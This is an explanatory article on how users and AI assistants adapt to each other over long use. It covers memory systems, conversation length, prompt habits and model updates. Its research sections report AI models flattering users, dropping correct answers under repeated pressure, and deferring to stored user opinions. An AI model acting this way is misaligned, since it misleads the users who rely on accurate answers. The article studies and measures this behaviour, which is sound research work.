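# How users and AI assistants adapt to each other over long interactions

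## What changes on each side when people use an assistant for a long time

An AI assistant is the chatbot or agent a user interacts with, which combines a language model with its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the service has stored about the user. People who use one for months change how they write to it, which jobs they give it and how much they believe it, and the answers they get change too. Researchers call this mutual adaptation, or co-adaptation, when the user and the assistant each change their behaviour in response to the other. Much of this is drift, meaning gradual change that nobody chose.

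Ines, an invented user, keeps the books for a small furniture importer and starts using an assistant in January. At first she writes long, polite requests and recalculates every figure. By March she has found that she gets a usable answer on the first try if she pastes the table first and names its columns, so she does that and drops the courtesies. She no longer asks for freight forecasts, which came out badly twice, and gives the assistant supplier letters instead. She has also stopped recalculating the VAT. One afternoon she doesn't correct a wrong exchange rate near the start of a conversation, and every later table in that conversation repeats it. She also mentions in passing that her firm would rather rent a warehouse than buy one. The service saves this as a note, and its later answers about warehouses lean towards renting. By May she is convinced that renting is right. In June the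 company behind the assistant replaces the model, and her method for tables stops working.

Ines changed her prompting habits, her choice of tasks, how much she trusted the assistant and, by May, one of her beliefs. Prompt adaptation is the change in how she words requests as she learns what the model responds to. On the assistant's side, the exchange rate was in the context, which is the text a model reads before it answers, including the conversation so far. The note about renting was memory, which is information the service stores after one session (one continuous conversation or piece of work) and puts into the context of later ones. The June change was a new model version. Each needs a different remedy, because starting a new conversation removes the exchange rate but not the note, and deleting the note doesn't bring back the old model.

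The model itself did not change between January and June. Answering questions does not alter its weights, which are the numbers set during training. Providers normally keep the weights fixed between releases and serve the same ones to everyone on that version. So when a user feels that the assistant has "learned" a preference, the usual explanation is that the text the model receives has changed. This can still have a large effect. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue that a user at interaction 500 faces a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at interaction 10, partly because of the user's own earlier behaviour. They also warn that silent model updates can alter the relationship without the user ever learning that somebody else made a decision. Their framework is theoretical, so it gives reasons to expect such changes but does not estimate their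 size.

### Three timescales

Within a session, over minutes or hours, the assistant's context grows with every turn, and the user rephrases requests, corrects the assistant or gives up. Across sessions, over days and months, the assistant accumulates memories, and the user develops habits and trust. Across model releases, the weights change, partly through training on users' reactions to earlier versions (see "How users' feedback shapes the next model"), and users have to find out again what works. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) sorts the research in nearly the same way, into adaptation within an episode, across sessions and over a system's lifecycle.

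Changes on different timescales interfere with each other. Ines learned her table trick over several sessions, and a release undid it in a day. Of these changes, a one-hour laboratory study would have captured only the exchange rate.

### A minimal notation

Let u(t) stand for the user's state at turn t: beliefs, prompting habits, choice of tasks, trust. Let y(t) be the assistant's answer at that turn, and e(t) everything else that acts on the user, such as colleagues or the news. Then

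u(t+1) = G( u(t), y(t), e(t) )

y(t) = F_v( c(t), m(s) )

In the first line, the user's next state depends on their current state, the last answer and outside events. In the second, F_v is model version v with fixed weights, c(t) is the conversation up to and including the current request, and m(s) is the memory the service loads into session s. Memory is also part of the context, but it has its own symbol because it persists after the session ends. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so F_v gives a probability distribution over possible answers, and y(t) is one sample from it.

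Two more lines say where the inputs come from:

c(t+1) = c(t) + y(t) + x(t+1)

m(s+1) = H( m(s), transcript of session s )

Here x(t+1) is the user's next request, which depends on u(t+1). The answer changes the user, who then writes a different request, and the model's next input includes that request. A release replaces F_v with F_v+1.

A one-way effect involves only part of this process. If Ines reads a price estimate, revises her own and closes the window, y has changed u, but her revised view has not affected the assistant. In a feedback loop, her revised view shapes her next request or the stored note, which shapes the next answer, which affects her view again. Feedback loops can also correct errors. If Ines had noticed the wrong exchange rate and said so, her correction would have shaped the next answer in the same way and removed the error. The section "When user and assistant reinforce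 each other's beliefs" covers the loops that researchers have looked for in chat logs.

Many experiments on advice can only find one-way effects. In the standard design, a participant gives an estimate, sees advice, and gives a second estimate, and the researcher computes how far the second moved towards the advice. The advice need not depend on the first estimate, as Çögenli (2026) points out in *Socioduality*. *Socioduality* instead uses a sequence of three moves, A1 → B1 → A2, in which B1 must respond to A1 and then visibly shape A2. If A is the user, the second condition fails when the user ignores the answer and asks what they were going to ask anyway. This condition is also the harder one to judge. When Çögenli had AI models apply the test to three real conversation records, the disagreements that remained were mostly about this condition. Passing the test establishes reciprocity over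 three moves. For mutual influence to build over a longer conversation, the change in A2 must also affect B2, and so on.

### Trust, reliance and three kinds of influence

Trust is a user's belief that the assistant will perform well, and reliance is acting on its output. A user can rely on output without trusting it. Ines, for example, may doubt a letter the assistant wrote but send it because the post goes at five. Reliance becomes over-reliance when the user accepts output that is wrong. The opposite error is disuse, which means rejecting a system that could do the job. Fabes and colleagues take the term from research on automation in the 1990s. Disuse would occur if the June model could forecast freight costs well but Ines never asked it to, because she had judged in February, correctly at the time, that the assistant could not.

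Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Anchoring is the influence that the first number or answer a person sees has on a later judgement, even without an argument. Persuasion is a change of belief caused by the assistant's reasons or appeals. Any of these could explain Ines's view of the warehouse. The answers may have favoured renting because the note recorded that her firm preferred it. An early rental figure may have set her idea of a fair price, or a good case for renting may have convinced her. Her opinion in May looks the same in every case, so a before-and-after survey of opinions cannot show which mechanism was at work.

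### Co-adaptive software and adaptive robots

The idea that users and software adapt to each other is older than language models. Mackay (1990), in *Users and Customizable Software*, defined co-adaptive phenomena as those in which the environment affects human behaviour and human behaviour affects the environment, and argued that the use of information technology is one. Her clearest example was an early email filter called the Information Lens, which its developers meant to rank messages before the user read them. Several users found a way to run the rules after reading, so that the filter filed their mail automatically. As Mackay recounts in *Responding to cognitive overload*, the developers redesigned the next version to allow both uses, and users repurposed that one too, writing "vacation rules" that deleted mail aggressively after a week away. Users and software adapted to each other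 from one release to the next, with developers doing by hand what training on user feedback now partly does. Users also resist new releases. In the same paper, 43% of 51 staff at MIT's Project Athena said they had customised their software to make it behave as it had before a system change.

When the machine adapts as well as the user, an improvement could come from either side. Cheamanunkul and Freund (2014), in *Co-adaptation in a Handwriting Recognition System*, asked 15 people to play a writing game on a touch screen for at least 20 sessions while the recogniser adapted to each person's handwriting. They scored each session by how much information got through per unit of time. They then ran a simulation on the same handwriting with the recogniser frozen in its starting state. The score still rose significantly between the first five sessions and the last five, so the users had changed.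 But the gain came from faster writing, which ordinary practice would produce with any recogniser, and the letters had not become easier to recognise.

*X2T* (2022) has a sharper test, using a typing interface that learns from its user's feedback. The researchers trained and tested this adaptive interface on input that people had produced while typing with a default interface. It performed worse than it did with input meant for it, which suggests that users had adapted to that particular system. Researchers could run a similar test on assistants by giving one model the prompts that users wrote for another.

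Robotics researchers have developed a formal model of how humans and robots adapt to each other. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues recruited people online to carry a simulated table out of a room with a robot, and analysed data from 69 of them. The table could go out in either of two orientations. One was better because it let the robot see the door, but the participants did not know this and had all chosen the other. If the human and the robot tried to turn the table in different directions, it did not move.

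In the bounded-memory model, the person infers the robot's plan from only the last k steps, then switches to that plan with probability α or keeps their own with probability 1 − α. α represents the person's adaptability. The robot cannot observe α, so it starts with no assumption about its value and updates its estimate after each disagreement, lowering it if the person insists and raising it if they give way. It yields to people who seem unadaptable and keeps to its own plan with those who seem adaptable. With this robot, 57% of participants ended up using the better orientation, compared with 26% with a robot that learned their preference by swapping roles with them. Participants also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that never yielded.

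In a pilot with memory length k = 1, the human and robot swapped plans back and forth in 23% of cases, like two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way. Because the robot remembered only one step, it treated the person's return to their original plan as giving way. The main experiment used k = 3.

A follow-up, *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* by Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), moved to a real robot arm that 51 people steered with a joystick towards one of two bottles. Whichever bottle a participant chose first, the experimenters made the other one the better goal. The robot's reward was 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the worse, less 0.32 for each step on which it seemed to be pursuing a different bottle from the human, so that about three steps of open disagreement used up the whole advantage. Of the 16 people who worked with this robot, 12 went to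 the better bottle in at least one of three trials. Of the 17 whose robot simply followed them, 15 took the worse bottle every time. Yet the obedient robot's trust ratings did not differ significantly from the adaptive one's. Its users had no complaint, and their ratings would not have told anyone that the results were the worst of the three groups. (The third group's robot always went to the better bottle and lost trust by it.)

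The model would need changes before it could be applied to months of chat, because it treats α as constant throughout a task, while a user's readiness to go along with an assistant changes over time. The robot in the model also knows which goal is better, but an assistant advising on a warehouse often does not. The model's developers expected more complicated behaviour when people reflect on a long history.

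### Why so few studies observe both sides

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works on adaptive collaboration between humans and AI. In 23 of them, neither side adapts because the design is a single exchange. The AI adapts to the human in 8, and the human adapts to the AI in 12. Both adapt in the other 7, some of which are theoretical or concern whole populations or groups. Only 11 of the 50 follow people beyond one episode. The reviewers chose works to cover the range of mechanisms and did not try to collect the whole literature, so 7 in 50 is not an estimate of how common studies of mutual adaptation are, though it does show that the reviewers found few when they looked for them.

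An earlier review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), seems to show the opposite, with 69 of 82 papers (84%) classed as two-way. But Kumar, Chen and Wang had searched for terms such as "co-adaptation" and "mutual learning" and included only papers on two-way adaptation. Their search ended before January 2024 and found mostly studies of robots and brain-computer interfaces, often with a few dozen participants or fewer. They also complain that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, which makes the work hard to find.

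Long-term studies of AI assistants are hard to run. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, list the difficulties of recruiting and keeping participants, fixing bugs during the study, choosing measures, and logging enough detail without invading privacy or wearing participants out with check-ins. Early enthusiasm can distort the first weeks of data. Model updates are also a problem, because a researcher who keeps one model running for six months may be studying an assistant that customers no longer use, while one who lets the provider update it cannot easily separate the effect of the update from the effect of time.

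Comparing users by how long they have used an assistant is much easier than following them for half a year, but it can introduce survivorship bias because it measures only those who kept using the product. If people who write poor prompts tend to quit, long-standing users will look skilled even if nobody has learned anything. Moghaddam and Alipour instead call for studying the same human-AI pairs over repeated episodes, tracking reliance throughout and comparing each pair's results every time with those of the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

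## How the assistant's answers change with conversation length and memory

The assistant's side of the process is easier to study than the user's, because researchers can test it in an afternoon instead of following a person for six months. They ask a model a question on its own, ask it again after a long conversation or a list of stored memories, and compare the answers. The model's weights are the same both times, so any difference comes from the added text or the randomness of text generation.

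### How earlier text affects a later answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the context and the answer so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the answer and runs the model again. The user's latest question is only the last part of the context, so when Ines asks in her fortieth message whether a warehouse rent is reasonable, the thirty-nine earlier messages and their replies also affect the probabilities.

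Some of that text records what the user thinks. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested questions with and without a wrong belief attached, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Adding the wrong belief raised error rates. How strongly a model responds to such a remark depends on its training (see "How users' feedback shapes the next model"), but the remark has no effect unless it is in the context.

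The assistant's own statements are in the context as well. Once it has used a wrong exchange rate in one table, that rate is part of the input for the next, and a table that agrees with it is usually more probable than one that corrects it. Knowing the right answer does not always prevent this kind of error. In an experiment that its researchers describe in Stuff, a technology news site, models first produced true and false statements about films and books, then checked them in a separate interaction. Finally the researchers brought up the false ones approvingly, with remarks like "I really love the scene where". Models sometimes accepted statements they had already marked as false. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes replies that worked accurate details about Hitler into film scenes that do not exist. (A chatbot's influence on its own later messages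 also matters in delusional chats, which "When user and assistant reinforce each other's beliefs" covers.)

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages by which memories reach the model. In extraction, a language model reads a transcript and writes short notes, such as "prefers renting a warehouse to buying". In retrieval, the system selects notes for a new conversation, sometimes by searching for those related to the question. In insertion, it places them in the context, often as a bulleted list before the question. Commercial assistants seem to usually skip the search and load a fixed set of notes at the start of each conversation, according to evidence cited in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The model sees the notes but not the old transcripts, so it reads that Ines's firm prefers renting, but not her reasons or what the assistant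 said in reply.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Most tests of sycophancy use short exchanges with no history. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at US colleges take their everyday text questions to a chatbot set up for the study for two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. These conversations averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens, compared with an average of 2.5 turns in WildChat, a widely used collection of real chats.

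The researchers then gave these histories to other models as well and measured two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive approval of the user, as when an adviser never suggests that the user might be at fault. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, as when a model slants an explanation of tax policy toward the user's politics without endorsing them.

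To measure agreement, the researchers took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, choosing ones where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They rewrote each as a question that any of the students could plausibly have asked, ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o then classified the answers, counting one as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300 answers.

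Each model answered with no context and with three kinds of context. The first was the student's real conversation. The second was a memory profile, which consisted of notes that a model had distilled from that conversation. The third was a control made of unrelated conversations that ChatGPT had generated. These were about as long as the student's own conversation and contained nothing about the student.

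| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with real conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The changes are regression estimates in percentage points. Gemini's 45-point increase would raise the share of answers in which it approves of the user from 30% to roughly 75%.

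The unrelated conversations also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Most of Gemini's 12-point rise with real conversations may therefore have had nothing to do with the student. The Llama figures are less reliable because long contexts sometimes made that model produce gibberish, and the researchers discarded 38% of the real conversations and 55% of the unrelated ones.

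The memory result is also hard to interpret because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may affect agreement more than the information about the user does. Their measure of how well a model understood a student's personality, available for two of the models, did not predict agreement.

How well the model understood the user did matter for perspective sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained possible US policies on topics such as abortion, trade and taxes, with and without the student's conversation in context. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. On average, including the conversation made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were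 rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it could infer nothing. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses about the students' politics were at least somewhat accurate according to 71% of the students, and Claude's according to 45%.

These findings all come from a small group of students over two weeks, and from histories that a single model helped to write. Jain and colleagues expect stronger mirroring over longer periods but did not test this. They also had to build their own memory profiles, because companies do not offer their memory features to outside programs.

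### What a memory note leaves out

Bensal and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, examined memory systems more directly with a benchmark called MIST (Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests). It contains 398 science and medicine questions and 200 moral dilemmas with widely agreed answers. For each one, a language model playing the user defended a mistaken view for up to four turns, while another model, playing the assistant, politely corrected it. The model under test then received the question alone, after the whole conversation, or with the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from it. The main measure counts only the questions that the model got right on its own:

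sycophancy = P( chooses the user's wrong option | chose correctly without context )

On the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong option 6.1% of the time after reading the whole conversation and 41.0% of the time when given Mem0's notes on it instead. The rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 16.2% to 69.8% for Kimi K2.5. Zep led to the least switching, with rates between 15.9% and 31.8% across five models. The effect was far smaller in science and medicine, where the highest rate for any model with any memory system was 14.4%.

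The whole conversation included the assistant's corrections, but Mem0's notes mostly omitted them. Mem0 returned an average of 1.3 notes, totaling 47 tokens, from each moral conversation. Its sycophancy rate was about the same whether the assistant in the conversation had endorsed the mistaken view (43.7%) or firmly contradicted it (42.1%). Zep's rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant objected, probably because Zep's notes preserve some of what the assistant said. What the user said mattered more, and Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9% when the simulated user eventually admitted the mistake.

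The researchers also tested whether the notes themselves or the prompt introducing them increased sycophancy, which Jain and colleagues could not separate. On the moral dilemmas, the notes produced 31.2% sycophancy when the prompt presented them as memories and 20.0% with the chat-history prompt. The full conversation with the memory prompt produced 21.4%. Both the notes and the prompt contributed, though the notes had the larger effect on average. Sycophancy fell by about half when the researchers replaced the notes with summaries of the conversation, and it did not rise consistently as the summaries got shorter, so the notes' brevity apparently does not explain their effect.

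MIST is a harsh test because the stored view always concerns the question the model answers next. The conversations are also synthetic. In a sample of 50 moral conversations, most annotators rated 76% as at least partly realistic.

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. They also used 1,986 multiple-choice questions about long dialogues to test how much each change reduced recall.

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral | Sycophancy, science | Recall accuracy |
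|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| With notes drawn from the assistant's turns too | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| With a summary in place of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The warning lowered recall by one point, perhaps because it also made the model discount memories that were true and useful. The other two changes improved recall slightly but have drawbacks. To make Mem0 extract the assistant's turns, the researchers relabelled them as the user's, and the resulting notes often recorded the misconception and its correction as one contradictory opinion held by the user. Summaries avoid that, but this version could not update an old summary when something changed, so Bensal and colleagues expect it to get worse as a user's history grows. They suggest, but did not test, keeping both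 sides' statements and attributing each to the correct speaker. Even with summaries, the moral rate was about twice the 6.1% that GPT-5.2 showed with the whole conversation.

### Personalisation or harmful agreement

Deleting every memory would solve the problem on MIST, but Ines would then have to explain her firm's letter format each time. A fair test has to separate useful adaptation like this from the harmful kind. For example, a user being vegetarian should change which recipes an assistant suggests but not what it says about the protein in beef.

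PersistBench tests both cases where memories harm an answer and cases where they help. In 200 of its 500 cases, the question calls for a neutral answer, and the model fails if it defers to a belief or attribute in the user's notes. Another 200 test for leakage, where the model brings a note about one part of the user's life into its answer to an unrelated question. In the remaining 100, the model needs the notes to answer well, so a model that ignored all memories would fail. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97% on the sycophancy cases and 53% on the leakage cases. GPT-5.2 failed least often on these two sets, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using memories it needed. Scores on the harmful and useful cases were only weakly related, so a model's skill at using memories is a poor guide to whether it will misuse them.

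Pulipaka and colleagues built the cases with a search procedure that rewarded combinations of notes and questions on which models failed, and they kept the ones on which models outside the search also failed. The 97% therefore comes from cases selected for weaknesses common to most models, and it does not mean that nearly all conversations with memory go wrong. Nobody knows how often ordinary users run into these weaknesses.

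*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy in a way that is easier to apply to everyday cases, as relying on an old memory when the task needs factual evidence, attention to where the memory applies, or newer information. By that definition, it would be a fault if the note about renting influenced an answer about market prices, advice on a friend's business, or an answer given after the firm had decided to buy.

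Jain and colleagues used the Reddit verdicts for the same purpose, since a student's history gives no reason to reverse a judgement that the student behaved badly. They had no such standard for the political explanations, where they say the point at which mirroring becomes excessive depends on one's values. Their perspective result therefore shows only that explanations moved towards the user's politics, which some users would consider good service.

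Because MIST has correct answers, Bensal and colleagues could also test simulated users who held the right view. With these users, memories or conversation history corrected 72% to 87% of the models' initially wrong moral answers and roughly 40% of their initially wrong science answers. At least on moral questions, the same mechanism moves answers toward the user's view whether that view is right or wrong. The section "How trust and reliance change with repeated use" covers how personalisation affects users.

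### Repeated pressure within a session

Within a single session, a user can also repeat a claim until the assistant accepts it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a *Scientific Reports* paper in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested this. They wrote 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to "Coffee stunts your growth", and gave each one to seven models 50 times in a row. They counted a reply as an error if it affirmed the statement, or if it rejected the statement but introduced another significant falsehood. Of 5,000 replies per model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made errors in four (0.08%), Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1% and ChatGPT 3.5 in 12.3%. The other four models stayed below 1.5%.

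ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth. In some conversations it alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers call reverberation. In those conversations, a user could leave with a wrong answer depending on when they stopped.

Rodriguez and colleagues then gave each model its false replies again in new conversations. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of theirs, according to Kelley in *Study*, the university's press release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four errors. These results suggest that the errors had persisted more because of the conversation than because the models lacked knowledge, and that a user who doubts an answer should check it in a new conversation.

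The newest of those seven models dates from January 2025. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) gives a better idea of when later models resist. The eight models it tested almost never gave up a well-known fact over three turns of pressure. The researchers then used logic puzzles in which the user insisted on a wrong answer, and varied how many clues a model had to combine to refute it. The models adopted the wrong answer 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough, and 48.0% of the time when they needed 12 or 16. Tests that use simple falsehoods such as "Cheese is green" would miss most of this weakness, and people are more likely to consult an assistant about things they cannot easily check themselves.

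That may help explain a less encouraging result from UNESCO and University College London, described in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026). Researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate questions. All 15 models gave up a significant share of their answers, mostly at the first objection. The report names only two of the 15 and gives no results by model, so readers cannot tell whether newer models did better. Illingworth ran 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and one of the three assistants gave way.

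Longer conversations can make a model more or less likely to agree with the user. In *MedPRESS* (2026), where patients press a model for five turns to accept unsafe medical beliefs, safe answers become less common as the conversation goes on. But *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that spreading the pressure over several turns increased sycophantic reasoning on the set of pathology images and reduced it on the other sets.

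Models are sometimes right to change their answers, so a count of changes alone does not separate good changes from bad ones. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a test of sixty models, counts a model as folding only when it abandons a position it should have kept, for example when it eventually agrees to write a sick note for a day the user was not ill. *BeliefShift* (2026) includes a test of whether models can tell new evidence from mere insistence. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares how often pressure makes a model drop a right answer with how often it makes it drop a wrong one. When the user claimed to be fairly confident, Claude Sonnet 5 and two Gemini Flash models were 22 to 35 percentage points more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, was 16.5 points more likely to drop a right answer than a wrong one when the user gave an opinion, although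 a plain expression of doubt moved it towards correct answers.

### Whether drift levels off

An assistant's answers can change even when nobody pressures it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated beliefs, meaning only the positions they gave on an issue when asked, before and after a task. In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, and nobody tried to persuade them. Grok 4 then changed its answer on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%, generally towards the politics of the material. When the models did their own web research, the changes were smaller, between 1.7% and 10.8%.

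Deliberate argument had more effect. GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9% after debating another model for ten rounds on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer risky requests. Geng and colleagues chose issues on which models tend to disagree, so the rates would be lower in ordinary conversation. The models also debated only other models, which may argue more fluently than most users.

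Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, the assistants' stated positions, such as support for veganism, moved early and then settled. Their actions, such as booking a vegan restaurant, kept changing. Someone who asks an assistant what it thinks could therefore conclude that it has stabilised while the choices it makes for the user are still shifting. The cause is unclear. Blanking out the sentences most relevant to a political question did not reliably reduce the effect of reading a text, so the effect may come more from the text's overall slant than from particular facts.

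Other researchers have studied whether an assistant loses track of its task. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, cite work by Laban and others in which models' answers gradually departed from the earlier conversation, often becoming incoherent or neglecting the goal. Many people assume that such errors keep accumulating. Dongre and colleagues tested this by comparing a model at each turn with a reference, GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the original goal. Their measure is

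D_t = D_KL( q_t ‖ p_t )

where q_t and p_t are the probabilities that the tested model and the reference give to possible next tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. They describe its path over a conversation as

D_t+1 = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here g is the model's systematic tendency to drift or recover, η_t is random variation and δ_t is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If g reduces large divergences, D settles around some level D* instead of growing without limit.

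In three open models, Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Qwen2 7B, divergence fluctuated within a band over eight to ten turns and sometimes fell. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it further, and the estimated level for the smaller Llama model fell from 20.4 to 17.6. A user can do the same by repeating the important instructions every few messages.

The researchers estimated D* by checking whether high divergence at one turn tends to be followed by a fall. Random fluctuation alone would produce that pattern too, so the flat curves are better evidence than the fitted equation. A flat curve can still reflect poor performance, since D* is a distance from the reference and a model may settle far from it. In the more realistic of the two tests, the models played the customer in a simulated service conversation, and the assistant was a separate program. Ten turns is also short compared with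 the conversations of Jain and colleagues' students, in which Llama 4 Scout sometimes stopped producing sensible answers altogether.

Newer models still show some of these effects but not others. Neither two weeks of conversation nor a memory profile significantly changed GPT-5.1's advice on personal conflicts, but its successor, GPT-5.2, took the user's side in 41% of MIST's moral dilemmas when it had Mem0's notes. The students' profiles described their general interests and habits, whereas MIST's notes stated the user's opinion on the exact question that followed. An assistant unaffected by a general profile may still be swayed by a saved opinion, such as the one Ines's service recorded when she mentioned that her firm would rather rent.

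## How users change their prompts and their choice of tasks

Users mostly learn to prompt by trial and error. They reword a request when the answer is poor and later reuse the wording that worked. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) reproduces the openings of one real user's seven conversations with a chatbot. The first begins with "Please" and asks for a Python program. By the fourth, the user has dropped "please" and "I need" and types a bare instruction. In the fifth, the user adds "simple words only in 60 words" to a question about customer service. The user later reuses nearly the same phrase when asking for a story and for the key ideas of an article.

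Users who learn this way see only the answers to the prompts they wrote. Models give a plausible reply to almost anything, so a clumsy prompt often gets an acceptable answer. Zhu and colleagues point out that the user then gets no signal that another wording would have done better. People could therefore change their prompts a lot without getting better results, or settle early on a habit that is just good enough. Researchers have to measure prompts and results separately to find out whether this happens.

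### The DALL-E experiment

The clearest measurement comes from image generators. For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2026), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked people online in December 2023 to reproduce a target picture as closely as they could, using at least ten prompts in 25 minutes. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote prompts without the user's knowledge, and did not tell them which. The final sample was 1,893 people. The models kept no record of earlier prompts, so any improvement between attempts had to come from the participant.

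The researchers generated ten images from every prompt and measured how similar each was to the target image. They used a neural network called CLIP to turn the images into lists of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is higher for more similar images. DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2 users, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, a gap that grew over successive attempts, and more often refined their last prompt instead of starting over.

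The better images could have come from the better model or from the different prompts. To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models. The figures show the change in similarity compared with prompts written for DALL-E 2 and run on it.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written with DALL-E 2 | baseline | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written with DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

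If Q(model, prompts) is the average similarity, the total gain splits into two parts:

total gain = [ Q(new, old) − Q(old, old) ] + [ Q(new, new) − Q(new, old) ]

The first bracket, what the better model adds when the prompts stay the same, was 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The second, what the adapted prompts add when the model stays the same, was 0.0079, or about 48% (p = 0.024).

The prompts written by DALL-E 3's users brought no significant gain on DALL-E 2. This suggests that these users had learned what their particular model could use, such as extra detail that DALL-E 2 could not turn into a closer copy, rather than how to write better prompts in general. If so, prompting skill is partly knowledge of one model, and some of it may lose its value when the model changes. Anyone who tests a new model with old prompts may also underrate it (see "Whether users' adaptation hides model failures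 in evaluations").

The 0.0020 gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), but the true effect could still be above zero. The margin of error is wide enough to include 0.0079, so this comparison alone cannot rule out that the new prompts helped both models equally. Measuring how much each set of prompts gained from the change of model gives a firmer comparison, because it uses the same prompts with both models. The old prompts gained 0.0084 and the new ones about 0.0144.

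The share of the gain attributed to users' adaptation, popularly summarized as half, also depends on the order of the steps. If the prompts change first and the model second, the prompts contribute only 0.0020, or 12%, and the joint effect of the two changes is counted as the model's. Jahani and colleagues chose the more natural order, since users normally get the new model first and then adjust to it. But most of the half attributed to users required both the new model and the new prompts.

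Jahani and colleagues describe the relationship with a formula:

quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort that goes into the prompts. Quality can approach 1, a perfect copy, but never exceed it. Because θ multiplies s and x, effort improves quality little when the model is weak. The formula predicts that a better model helps the weakest results most, and that the gap between users' results then widens as they rewrite their prompts. The data matched the first prediction, but the gain from adapted prompts did not differ detectably between the low and high ends of the results.

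How much users gain by adapting their prompts depends heavily on the task. In mid-2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,857 people who designed logos from a short brief, such as one for a family-owned brewery in Vermont. An AI model compared the logos in pairs, and the researchers used its choices to calculate quality scores. DALL-E 3's users again wrote prompts about 25% longer, and their logos were much better. But the image model accounted for about 93% of the gain, and the adapted prompts for only about 7%, which was not statistically significant. People adapted in much the same way in both experiments, but this clearly improved the results only in the first. When the target is fixed, each detail the user adds correctly brings the result closer to it, whereas a brief can be met in many ways. Ines's table of costs, which has one right layout, is probably closer to the first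 case, and a friendly letter to a supplier closer to the second.

In each experiment, GPT-4 rewrote the third group's prompts without the participants' knowledge, usually by adding detail. In the copying task, this removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, because the added details often had nothing to do with the target. In the logo task, it made no significant difference. Hidden rewriting also interferes with trial and error, because users are judging the result of a prompt they did not write.

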